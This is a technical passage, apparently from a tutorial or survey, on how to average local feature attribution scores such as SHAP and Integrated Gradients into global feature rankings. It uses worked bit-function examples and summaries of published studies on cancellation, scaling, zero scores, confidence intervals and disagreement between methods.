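One advantage of signed means is that they add up to the mean output minus the baseline output if the method satisfies completeness. The signed means for Integrated Gradients in the first table add up to 1.55, the mean of F. Mean absolute scores generally do not add up to anything meaningful.

Scores with opposite signs cancel when they are averaged. This happens to the XOR bits, x3 and x4, under occlusion with a baseline of zeros. The score of x3 is +1 when x3 is 1 and x4 is 0, −1 when both are 1, and 0 when x3 is 0. Its signed mean is therefore 0, the same as for the unused bit x7, even though its mean absolute score is 0.5, the same as for x2.

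With SHAP the cancellation affects every bit. If the bits are independent and the background has the same distribution as the samples, the signed mean of every SHAP value is exactly 0, whatever the function. The proof takes three steps:

1. The SHAP value of bit i for a sample x is an average difference in output between two strings. One has x's values for a set S and for i, the other has x's values for S only, and both take the remaining bits from a background string x′.

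2. Now average over x as well. Both strings are mixtures of bits from x and x′. Since the bits are independent, and each has the same chance of being 1 in x as in x′, every mixture has the same distribution as an ordinary sample.

3. The output therefore has the same average for both strings, so their difference averages 0 for every S. The weighted average over the sets S is 0 too.

The result holds without independence, though independence makes the proof shorter. With a single baseline x′, swapping x and x′ reverses the signs of the Shapley values, because the steps that add features one by one to get from x′ to x can be undone in reverse order to get from x to x′. If the same data serve as samples and as background, every pair of strings occurs in both directions, so the scores cancel in the average. The same argument works for Integrated Gradients, whose straight path can be followed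 in either direction, so the signed means of expected gradients are also 0. Conditional filling gives the same result because averaging a conditional average gives the overall average.

A nonzero signed mean of SHAP values thus comes from sampling error or a difference between the explained samples and the background. If someone explains only the samples of one class and uses all the data as the background, the signed means show what sets that class apart. This can be useful, but it doesn't measure how much the network relies on a bit in general.

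The result assumes that all the scores explain the same output, but many people explain the output for whichever class the network predicts. Suppose the raw score for class 1 is 2a − 1, the raw score for class 0 is 1 − 2a, and a is 1 in half of the samples. For the class 1 output, a scores +1 or −1, with a signed mean of 0. For the predicted class, a scores +1 every time because it always supports the prediction, so its signed mean is 1.

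### Averaging before or after taking absolute values

Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, use both orders of operation. Their data consist of several signals recorded together, called channels, and they want to discard the channels that a classifier doesn't need. They train a fast classifier, compute scores for up to 50 samples per class, and then summarize each channel in two ways:

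- Average first, then take the absolute value. This gives a low score to channels whose scores have mixed signs, which they regard as uncertain.

- Take absolute values first, then average. This finds the most active channels, regardless of sign.

They sort each list, cut it where the curve of sorted scores bends, and keep only the channels that remain in both lists. On simulated data with 20 informative and 20 uninformative channels, their best version kept 19 of the informative channels and none of the uninformative ones. Three larger classifiers retrained on those 19 channels had a mean accuracy of 0.735, compared with about 0.725 on all 40. On four real datasets, the different versions discarded 80–89% of the channels, and mean accuracy ranged from 0.665 to 0.692, compared with 0.665 on the full data.

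This is good evidence that the combined procedure works for shrinking data. It doesn't show which order is better, because Serramazza and colleagues report accuracy only for channels that pass both cuts. It also doesn't show that requiring input bits to pass both cuts is a good idea. Under occlusion with zeros, x3 and x4 would fail the cut based on signed means, even though their mean absolute scores are as high as x2's.

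Even the absolute rule allows some cancellation, because it averages each channel's scores over time, with their signs kept, before taking absolute values. A channel that scores +1 at one moment and −1 at the next, in every sample, gets 0 under both rules.

Papry, Spinnato and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks*, put a switch at this step. Their networks predict whether a radio link will fail within the next day, from measurements over several days. For one sample, the score of a feature is

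Σ over time steps of [(1 − α)·s + α·abs(s)]

where α is either 0 or 1. With α = 0 the signs stay, and with α = 1 they go. Papry and colleagues then take a plain mean over samples. The channel with alternating scores of +1 and −1 would get 0 with α = 0, and 2 with α = 1 if there are two time steps.

They chose α = 0 because they explained only correctly predicted failures. In that group, a positive score means the feature pushed toward the right answer. For their larger network on the rural data, two measurements of link quality had average scores of +0.488 and +0.314, together almost 86% of the total. Weather features were close to 0. By the argument above, the signed means would all have been near 0 if they had explained a representative sample of their background data.

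Papry and colleagues report no results for α = 1, so we cannot tell from the averages alone whether weather features hardly affect the network or have effects that cancel out. The individual scores they examined for temperature and precipitation were scattered without a clear pattern. They also trained a smaller network without weather data. It had a higher F1 score, a combined measure of missed failures and false alarms, than the original network, at 0.94 compared with 0.90 on rural data and 0.83 compared with 0.69 on urban data. Good predictions therefore did not require weather data, but the original network may still have used them.

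For a general ranking of bits, the safer default is to take absolute values before any averaging. A signed mean also helps when the direction of the effect matters, and comparing the two rankings shows where positive and negative values cancelled.

### Scaling each sample before averaging

Some samples have much larger scores than others, and a plain average gives them more influence. One can prevent this by dividing the absolute scores in each sample by their sum, so that every sample contributes a total of 1. Suppose three samples give two bits these scores:

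| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 1, scaled | Bit 2, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Sample 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Sample 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 3.4 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Bit 1 ranks first under the raw average because of one sample, while bit 2 ranks first under the scaled average because it has the largest share in two out of three samples. The raw average measures how much of the total movement in the output came from each bit. The scaled average measures the share of the credit a bit gets in an average sample.

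For F, scaling the Integrated Gradients scores lowers x1 from second place to fourth. The scaled averages are 0.31 for x2, 0.16 each for x3 and x4, 0.07 for x1, and slightly less for x5 and x6. Scaling reduces a score of 3 to at most 1, so x1 loses most of its advantage in the few samples where it matters.

In about 17% of the samples, F and all the scores are zero, so the divisor is zero. The averages here count these samples as zeros. Leaving them out would raise all the averages by the same factor, so the ranking would stay the same.

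The divisor should be the sum of the absolute scores, not the signed sum. Scores of 1 and −0.99 have a signed sum of 0.01, so dividing by it turns them into 100 and −99. Dividing by the sum can change the ranking only if it is done before averaging. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) converts mean absolute scores into percentages after averaging, which leaves the ranking unchanged because every feature's average is divided by the same number.

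In *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits*, Yelmen, Alver and colleagues (2024) scaled each sample's attribution scores before averaging. They trained networks to distinguish 1,814 people with schizophrenia from 7,325 controls using 290,522 positions in the genome. For each patient, they divided the absolute scores by their sum, then averaged the results over patients. They reason that scaling turns each score into a measure of contribution, which makes samples comparable.

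Yelmen and colleagues tested the whole procedure on simulated traits with 100 or 1,000 causal positions, and also averaged over ten networks. Compared with logistic regression, the standard tool, Integrated Gradients had fewer false positives in most settings but usually found fewer of the causal positions. On the real data, they found one region of the genome with a strict threshold and several with a looser one, while logistic regression found nothing significant. They don't compare scaled with unscaled averages, so the results support the procedure as a whole but don't show whether scaling helps.

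The argument for scaling is stronger when the scores are gradients of a probability. In a network with a single sigmoid output, the slope of the probability p for each feature is the slope of the raw score times p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so uncertain samples get about 25 times the weight of confident ones in a plain average. All the features in a sample share the factor, so scaling removes it and makes the saliency identical for the probability and the raw score. This is not exactly true of Integrated Gradients, because the factor changes along the path.

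Scaling is less attractive when the size of the scores is informative. If a network has tiny, noisy scores in most samples, scaling gives that noise as much weight as the scores from samples in which the network detected a pattern. This could happen with a ciphertext classifier that recognizes only a small fraction of its inputs.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) also averages scaled scores to get a global ranking, and describes the result as "a coarser and different quantity" than the local scores. In its tests on two tabular datasets, the global rankings from five attribution methods were nearly equal in quality, differing by at most 0.010 in the area under an accuracy curve. The paper's own method was designed to give better local scores, so an average of this kind is a poor test of it.

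### Which samples to average over

The ranking also depends on which samples go into the average. Suppose a network classifies a sample as positive when F is at least 3, which happens in about 16% of samples. Here are the mean Integrated Gradients scores with zeros as the baseline:

| Samples | x1 | x2 | x3 and x4, each | x5 and x6, each | x7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
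| F at least 3 | 1.92 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0 |
| F below 3 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.1 | 0 |

x1 ranks far ahead when attributions are averaged over the positive class, but ties with the unused x7 over the negative class. The network computes the same function in both classes. The rankings differ because every negative sample has x1 = 0, and with a baseline of zeros, an input of 0 gets no attribution even when it kept the output low.

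The quality of the scores can also differ by class. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) tested attributions on simulated signals whose relevant moments were known. In one task, Integrated Gradients scored 0.26 for one class and 0.65 for the other on an adjusted measure of how well it picked out those moments. A combined average would hide this difference. The SHAP library can make such differences easy to see by drawing separate bars for each group of samples.

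Restricting the average to one class makes the most sense for rare events. In the radio study, only 0.3% of the rural samples and 0.06% of the urban ones were failures. A feature that scores 0.488 in every rural failure and 0 in every other rural sample would average 0.0015 across all rural samples. Papry and colleagues avoided such a low average by leaving out the normal samples, but their ranking applies only to failures.

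They also left out the failures that the network missed. This keeps errors from distorting the results, but those samples are needed to study why the network fails. Leaving out errors also helps less when accuracy is low. Suppose a ciphertext classifier recognizes 10% of its inputs and guesses on the rest. It is right 55% of the time, but 45 of those 55 percentage points are lucky guesses. Of the samples kept, 82% would therefore reveal little about what the network has learned.

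Yelmen and colleagues compared a few combinations of samples and baselines in preliminary tests. Using only patients, with a baseline of zeros, gave fewer false positives and more true positives than using patients and controls with the average genome as the baseline. Both the samples and the baseline changed, so this comparison doesn't show which of them helped. Using only patients, with controls as baselines, also did worse than using zeros, which suggests that at least part of the difference came from the baseline.

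Another option is to average only over the samples in which a feature is present, so that the rarity of x1 no longer lowers its score. For F, averaging over samples in which the bit is 1 gives 3 for x1, 1 for x2, 0.5 for each XOR bit and 0.25 for each AND bit.

The drawback is that rare features get unreliable averages. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, describe the problem for words. Their local method, Anchor, marks a word as an anchor if keeping it in place makes the prediction very likely to survive random changes to the rest of the text. They consider two common ways of turning these marks into a global score:

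- The square root of the number of times the word is an anchor. This favors frequent words. If "the" occurs 10,000 times and is wrongly marked in 2% of cases, it scores √200, or about 14. A word that is an anchor in 90 of its 100 occurrences scores only 9.5.

- The share of the word's occurrences in which it is an anchor. This gives the word with 90 anchors a score of 0.9, but a word that occurs once and happens to be an anchor gets a perfect 1.

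An alternative rule compares a word's share of all anchors with its share of all non-anchors, which penalizes common words like "the" without giving the top score to every word that appears only once. In a spam-detection task, removing the words it ranked highest affected the predictions more than removing the words chosen by the simpler rules. Ciphertext bits rarely raise this problem of very common or very rare features, since each bit is 1 about half the time. It can arise for error-correction measurements, where a 1 signals an error and may be very rare.

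A global ranking also has limited use for a single sample. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares how well local and global scores predict the effect of switching off a feature inside a language model in one sentence. According to the paper, the comparison favors local scores for a trivial reason, which is that the features that rank highest globally are often inactive in a given sentence, and switching off an inactive feature changes nothing. Similarly, x1 has the largest root mean square score for F, but it is already 0 in 90% of samples.

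### Separate averages for different regions

Another option is to divide the samples into groups in which the network behaves differently and average within each group. For F, the flip effects of x3 average 0 over all samples, but +1 over those where x4 is 0 and −1 over those where x4 is 1. F's dependence on x3 is therefore visible in the two signed group averages but not in the signed average over all samples.

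This requires knowing where to divide the data. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, propose finding the groups automatically:

1. Train a model on all the features, and one further model without each feature.

2. For each sample, record how much worse the prediction gets without each feature.

3. Group samples that have similar records, using a clustering algorithm.

4. Average the records within each group, and use the result as the explanation for every sample in it.

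They tested this on functions with known answers. One of them equals X1 + X2 when X6 is at most 0, and X3 + X4 otherwise. For each sample, they checked whether the two top-ranked features were the two in use, leaving out X6 because it only selects the formula. The regional averages were right 97% of the time. A single global average was right 50% of the time, as expected, since all four features are equally important overall. SHAP was right 41% of the time, partly because it also includes sets in which X6 is absent, which adds importance to the features in the formula that the sample doesn't use.

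The regional method's advantage shrank on a harder function that included products of features. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for the global average and 44% for SHAP. When given the true regions, it was right 94% of the time, so most of its errors came from the clustering.

The comparison between regional and global averages shows the effect of averaging more clearly than the comparison with SHAP, because regional and global averages use the same underlying score. The comparison with SHAP changes both the score and the averaging. When Amoukou and Brunel instead clustered SHAP values and averaged them within each group, the result was no better than ordinary SHAP on a real diabetes dataset. Regional averaging therefore doesn't improve every kind of score.

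Dropping the signs can also make the regions impossible to find. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a function that equals X2 when X1 ≥ 0 and −X2 when X1 < 0. Their records use squared differences, which look the same in both regions, but adding the signed differences separates the regions.

XOR's flip effects also differ only in sign. One could therefore split each bit's signed flip effects by the value of every other bit. A 64-bit ciphertext requires 64 × 63 = 4,032 such comparisons, so some sizeable differences will appear by chance unless each average uses many samples.

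## Does an average score near zero mean that a bit is unused?

People often discard the lowest-ranked features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that this is unsafe with mean absolute SHAP values, because a feature can score exactly 0 on every sample even though the output depends on it.

### Zero on every sample

SHAP with marginal filling runs the network on mixtures of samples, and some of these mixtures never occur in the data. The network's behavior on those mixtures can cancel its behavior on real samples.

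Bhattacharjee and colleagues' main example has two features, and all the data points lie on a ring. The output varies with both features, but the first feature's SHAP value is 0 everywhere on the ring. Combining the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another usually gives a point off the ring, and they chose the outputs at those points to make the scores cancel.

They found this function with linear programming, which works because SHAP values are linear in the function's outputs. They divided the plane into a grid, required a score of 0 in every cell that contains data, and maximized the difference in output between two cells that differ only in the first feature. Even a 3 × 3 grid with data in four cells is enough.

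The same thing can happen with three bits. Suppose x1 is a fair random bit, and x2 and x3 are always equal to each other and are 1 half the time, independently of x1. Let the output be

- x1 if x2 = x3

- −5·x1 if x2 ≠ x3

In the data, x2 always equals x3, so the output is x1. The table shows how to calculate the SHAP value of x1 for the sample 100.

| Bits already present | Average output before adding x1 | Average output after | Change | Weight |
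|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| x2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1/6 |
| x3 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1/6 |
| x2 and x3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum is 0. The other three kinds of sample also give 0, so the only bit that matters in the data has a mean absolute score of 0. All the attribution goes to x2 and x3, which each score 1/4 or −1/4.

Training is unlikely to produce such an exact cancellation, but a partial one is enough to distort a ranking. If the output is c·x1 when x2 ≠ x3, the score of x1 is ±(5 + c)/12. Its size is 1/2 when c = 1 and only 1/4 when c = −2, although the outputs on the data are the same in both cases. Someone could also arrange the cancellation on purpose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that Slack and colleagues exploited the same weakness in 2020 to make an unfair model look fair.

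### When a zero is enough

The remedy is to look at scores on inputs outside the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as all inputs in which each feature has a value it takes somewhere in the data. If every bit takes both values in the data, the extended support is all 2ⁿ bit strings. In the three-bit example, it adds the four strings with x2 ≠ x3, where x1 scores 1 or −1.

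They prove that a feature's SHAP value is 0 on the whole extended support if and only if the function ignores the feature there. If a bit's SHAP value is 0 on that whole support, every flip effect is 0, so the bit is safe to drop.

Checking every string is impossible for a 64-bit ciphertext, so they also prove a version for averages. It uses the extended distribution, in which each feature has the same frequencies as in the data but is independent of the others. Suppose the output is always between 0 and 1, and a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is at most ε when both the samples and the background are drawn from this distribution. Then some function that ignores the feature approximates the original with a mean squared error below n²ε.

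For bits, this follows from the previous section's decomposition of a SHAP value into a single effect and equal shares of joint effects. Because the features are independent here, these effects are uncorrelated, so they cannot cancel over the whole distribution. An effect shared by k features adds its variance divided by k² to the mean squared score. Since k is at most n, the variance lost by dropping the feature is at most n² times the mean squared score. The mean squared score is at most the mean absolute score, because no score here is larger than 1 in absolute value.

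The factor n² makes the bound weak when the input has many bits. With 64 bits, n² is 4,096. If every score of a bit is 0.001 or −0.001, the bound is 4.1, which is useless for outputs between 0 and 1. The mean squared score gives a bound of 0.004, so it is the better average for this purpose.

However, the factor n² is sometimes necessary. If a network outputs the XOR of 64 bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, flipping any bit always changes the output. But the 64 bits share this effect equally, so each scores only 1/128 or −1/128, about 0.008 in size, while a bit that determined the output alone would score 1/2 or −1/2.

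### Shuffling the columns

Bhattacharjee and colleagues turn the theorem into a simple procedure:

1. Put the samples in a table with one column per feature, and shuffle each column separately.

2. Run KernelSHAP with the shuffled rows as both the samples and the background.

3. Average the absolute scores of each feature.

Shuffling keeps the frequency of each bit but breaks the correlations between bits. It requires no change to the SHAP software. The bound for KernelSHAP has an extra term for sampling error, but it holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values poorly.

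In the three-bit example, shuffling raises the mean absolute score of x1 from 0 to 1. It also raises the scores of x2 and x3 from 0.25 to 0.75, although the output on real samples never depends on them. So a low score after shuffling can justify dropping a bit, but a high score doesn't show that the bit matters on real data.

Even the guarantee for low scores covers only the error on shuffled data. Suppose there are 21 bits, of which x1 is random and the other 20 always equal each other. The output is x1 if those 20 bits agree and 0 otherwise. On real data the output is always x1, and the ordinary mean absolute SHAP value of x1 is about 0.27. After shuffling, the 20 bits agree in only one row in 524,288, so the score of x1 is almost 0. Dropping x1 would hardly change the error on shuffled data, but it would ruin the predictions on real data.

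Computing the average both with and without shuffling is therefore worthwhile. A simpler check is also available for bits: flipping the bit in every real sample. If the output never changes, the network doesn't need that bit to produce its outputs on those samples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues aim to make an existing practice safer, and they don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for eliminating features either.

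The theorem also does not guarantee that the features that matter are ranked correctly. An example comes from a dispute about Shapley values in Boolean classifiers, whose inputs and outputs are all bits.

### Relevant bits that score zero

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their values in the sample guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed.

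In one of Huang and Marques-Silva's functions, x3 selects the output, which is x1 if x3 = 0 and x2 if x3 = 1. Their value function averages the output over all strings that agree with the sample on the bits present. All strings are equally likely, so the bits are independent, and marginal and conditional filling give the same scores. They give the scores for the sample 111, and the same formula gives the other rows.

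| x1 | x2 | x3 | Output | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Score of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.375 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | 0.125 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0 |

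For the sample 111, the bits x2 and x3 together guarantee an output of 1, but neither does so alone. So x3 is relevant even though its score is 0.

An irrelevant bit can also get the largest score. Another of Huang and Marques-Silva's functions is 1 when x4 is 1 and exactly one of x1, x2 and x3 is 0. For the sample 1111, the output is 0, and x4 is irrelevant because the other three bits already guarantee that output. But x4 gets a score of 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with such mismatches exist for arbitrarily large numbers of bits.

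Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, counted the mismatches in all 65,534 non-constant functions of four bits. In 11.9% of the functions, at least one of the 16 samples has a relevant bit with a score of 0, and in 1.9%, at least one has an irrelevant bit with the largest score. Their totals imply that these mismatches occur in about 4% and 0.2% of samples, respectively. An irrelevant bit has a nonzero score in about 75% of samples.

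They conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. But a Shapley value measures something different from a test of relevance. In the sample 1111, x4 = 1 makes an output of 1 more likely than a random x4 would, and the Shapley value includes this effect even though the other bits already determine the output. The logical definition is the better choice for finding which bits guarantee the output.

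The NeurIPS conference rejected the *Refutation* paper in 2023, though *Communications of the ACM* later accepted an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that the examples were all Boolean by looking for the same problems in other classifiers. Other researchers have responded by proposing different scores. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) lists several, including one by Biradar and colleagues that uses measures of voting power.

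Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, blame the way SHAP defines its scores and propose a new definition that keeps the Shapley value. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) still call the current use of Shapley values a prime example of a provable lack of rigor.

These examples do not contradict the theorem about zero scores, because they concern single samples. Averaged over all eight rows of the table, the mean absolute score of x3 is 0.125, which shows that the function uses it. The ranking is still misleading, because flipping any one of the three bits changes the output in half of the rows, yet x1 and x2 have mean absolute scores of 0.25, twice that of x3.

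### How precise is an average score?

So far the averages have been exact. In practice they come from a limited number of samples, and each score may itself be an estimate.

*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) notes that once a model is trained, its Shapley values on independent test samples count as independent draws from one distribution. With N samples, an approximate 95% interval for a mean absolute score is therefore

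mean ± 1.96 · (standard deviation of the absolute scores) / √N

With the data as the background, the absolute scores of x1 in the example function F have a standard deviation of 0.72, so 1,000 samples give an interval of about 0.54 ± 0.045, which includes x2's score of 0.5.

The interval treats the trained network and the background as fixed, so it leaves out how much the score would change after retraining or with a different background. If the background consists of 100 random samples, the share of them with x1 = 1 varies with a standard deviation of 0.03, which shifts the mean score of x1 by about 0.07. This shift is three times the standard error from explaining 1,000 samples, and explaining more samples does not reduce it. Repeating the calculation with new background samples measures this error.

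Whitehouse and colleagues show that if the aim is to learn about the data rather than about one network, averaging a fitted model's SHAP values gives a biased estimate, because the model's errors do not shrink fast enough as the data grow. They add correction terms, and for the mean absolute score they also replace the absolute value's kink at 0 with a smooth curve. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) gives confidence intervals and tests for another kind of importance, which divides a model's predictive power among the features.

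### The noise floor

Estimated scores have a further bias, because taking absolute values turns noise into a positive average. If the true score is 0 and the estimate has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the mean absolute estimate is σ·√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. With σ = 0.05, an unused bit appears to score 0.04, and averaging over more samples brings the result closer to 0.04 rather than to 0. A bit whose true score is always 0.05 or −0.05 appears to score about 0.058, so the noise hides most of the difference.

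KernelSHAP can give an unused bit a nonzero score when it uses only a sample of the possible sets of bits. You can measure this noise by adding a few random bits to the input and removing them before running the network. Their true scores are 0, so their mean absolute estimates are roughly what an unused bit would get.

Another solution is to estimate each score twice with independent random sets and average the product of the two estimates. If the errors average 0, the result estimates the mean squared score without this bias. Methods that add features one at a time avoid the problem for unused bits, because adding an unused bit never changes the output, so its estimate is exactly 0.

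Even a score of exactly zero does not prove that a bit is unused. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) constructs intervals for a feature's score on a new sample and describes a narrow interval around zero as necessary but not sufficient evidence that the feature is uninformative. In the three-bit example, such an interval for the SHAP value of x1 would have zero width, although x1 determines the output.

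### When are two ranks too close to call?

To compare two bits, one should subtract their absolute scores in each sample and compute a confidence interval for the mean difference. If the interval includes 0, we can't tell from the data which bit ranks higher. Checking whether the bits' separate intervals overlap is less reliable, because both scores come from the same samples and can be correlated.

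For the selector function, one of x1 and x2 always has an absolute score of 0.375 and the other has 0.125. With 100 samples, the standard error of the mean difference between their absolute scores is 0.025, but treating the scores as independent would give only 0.018.

Ranking many bits requires a stricter standard for calling two scores different, because some pairs will differ by chance alone. 64 bits form 2,016 pairs. With a simple correction, two scores must differ by about 4.2 standard errors, instead of 2, to keep the chance of any false separation below about 5%. Comparing only neighbors in the finished ranking does not remove the need for a correction, since the same data determined which bits are neighbors. One can instead choose a few pairs using half of the samples and test them on the other half.

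### Adding direction to a ranking

*φ-Table* proposes reporting regression results alongside mean absolute SHAP values. It selects the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values, then fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output from them. For each feature, the table lists the SHAP score, the regression coefficient, its 95% interval and its p-value. It also reports the regression's fidelity, meaning how much of the variation in the model's output it explains, and how stable the coefficients are when the samples are redrawn.

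The paper tests this in four experiments:

- On simulated data with known feature roles, the regression always found the right sign for features with a simple positive or negative effect. About 56% of the features that SHAP selected had no clear direction.

- On seven real datasets with simulated outcomes, the intervals contained the reference coefficients 97–100% of the time for six datasets, but only 75% of the time for California house prices.

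- With the real outcomes, the share of selected features without a clear direction ranged from 0% to 36%.

- When the samples were redrawn, the coefficients were stable for most datasets but not for California house prices, where the regression explained 78% of the variation in the model's output.

In one table for the California data, average occupancy ranks second by SHAP, but its coefficient is −0.028, with an interval from −0.122 to 0.066. The ranking alone would not show that this feature has no clear overall direction.

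The intervals are for the coefficients, so they do not show whether two SHAP ranks are distinguishable. They also do not account for using the same samples to select the features. The three experiments on real datasets used random forests, so they provide no direct evidence about neural networks.

For bits, the coefficient is most useful alongside the score. With all seven bits of F included, the standardized coefficients are 0.74 for x1, 0.41 for x2, 0.20 for each AND bit, and 0 for x3, x4 and x7. The XOR bits x3 and x4 have a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.25, while the unused x7 has 0. When a bit has a coefficient near 0 but a score clearly above 0, that is a reason to look for an interaction rather than discard the bit.

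## How far do the methods agree, and why do they differ?

People often run several attribution methods on one network and get a different ranking from each. Some differences come from sampling noise, but many remain when every score is computed exactly. How large the differences look depends heavily on the measure of agreement.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) proposes six measures for comparing two explanations of the same prediction. Four use only each explanation's top k features, ranked by the size of their scores. The other two compare how the two explanations rank a chosen set of features, which can include all of them.

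The sample 0110101 of the example function F shows how far the measures can diverge. As the comparison of baselines showed, Integrated Gradients with the midpoint as baseline and SHAP with the data as background give every bit of this sample the same score except x1. Its score is −1.5 under Integrated Gradients and −0.3 under SHAP. Integrated Gradients ranks the top three bits x1, x2, x6, and SHAP ranks them x2, x6, x1. Both then rank x3 and x4, which tie, followed by x5 and x7.

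| Measure | Share of the top k features that are | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | in both lists | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign agreement | in both lists, with the same sign | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | in both lists, at the same position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Signed rank agreement | in both lists, with the same position and sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

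With k = 3, feature agreement is perfect and rank agreement is zero. Both measures that use all seven bits are high. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, is 0.89. Pairwise rank agreement, the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order, is 19 out of 21, or 0.90.

Krishna and colleagues also tried a less strict version of rank agreement, which gives partial credit for a shared feature if the two methods rank it at close positions. For this pair, the score is 0.56 at k = 3.

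Some scores depend on how ties are handled. Rank agreement at k = 5 is 0.4 only if both lists put x3 and x4 in the same order, as software does if it breaks ties by column number. If the lists put them in opposite orders, it is 0. The plain gradient of the polynomial version of F has more ties, because x2, x3, x4 and x6 all have slopes of size 1 in this sample. Its top three are x1 and any two of those four, so its feature agreement with SHAP at k = 3 can be 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The formula for pairwise rank agreement treats a tie as if the feature listed later had ranked higher, so renumbering the bits can change the result.

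The measures also have different average values for unrelated rankings. For two random rankings of n features, feature agreement on the top k averages k/n, rank agreement 1/n, pairwise rank agreement 1/2 and rank correlation 0. With the top 5 of 7 features, feature agreement averages 0.71 for random rankings and cannot fall below 0.6, because any two sets of five out of seven share at least three members. With the top 5 of 64 ciphertext bits, the random average is 0.08.

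### Averaging the agreement or comparing the averages

Krishna and colleagues compute each measure on every test sample and average the results. Comparing two global rankings instead can give the opposite answer.

For F, Integrated Gradients with the midpoint scores x1 at 1.5 or −1.5, so x1 ranks first in every sample. SHAP ranks x1 first only when x1 is 1, so the average feature agreement at k = 1 is 10%. But both methods give the same global ranking by mean absolute score: x1, then x2, then a four-way tie between x3, x4, x5 and x6, then x7.

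The reverse can happen too. Suppose two methods score two bits on ten samples:

| | Bit 1, nine samples | Bit 2, nine samples | Bit 1, tenth sample | Bit 2, tenth sample | Bit 1, mean | Bit 2, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First method | 1 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 2.9 | 2 |
| Second method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |

In each of the ten samples, the methods rank the bits in the same order, yet their averages rank them in opposite orders. Low agreement between local scores is therefore a reason to check whether the global rankings differ, but it doesn't show that they do.

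### What Krishna and colleagues found

Krishna and colleagues based their measures on interviews with 25 data scientists from three US companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often met disagreement between methods. The data scientists looked for differences in the set of top features (21 people), the signs (19), the order of the top features (18) and the order of particular features they cared about (16). Because 24 of them thought that the raw scores of different methods are not directly comparable, none of the six measures uses those scores directly.

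The experiments covered four datasets:

| Data | What the models predict | Features | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant has a high risk score for reoffending | 7 | Logistic regression, neural network, random forest, boosted trees |
| German Credit | Whether a loan applicant is a high risk | 20 | The same four |
| AG News | The topic of a news sentence | Words | A recurrent network |
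| ImageNet | The object in a picture | Pixels, or segments of the picture | A convolutional network |

The six methods were the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. Tree models have no gradients, so only LIME and KernelSHAP applied to them. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples or steps until the scores hardly changed, or used far more than is usually recommended, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

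The comparison on COMPAS used the top 5 of the 7 features. For the neural network, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures, as they would also be for random rankings. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement fell as k, the number of top features compared, grew. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative on several samples.

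On both COMPAS and German Credit, the methods disagreed about as much or more when explaining the neural network than when explaining logistic regression, and their disagreement was similar for the two tree models. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may be harder to explain consistently. This is plausible, but each dataset had only one model of each kind.

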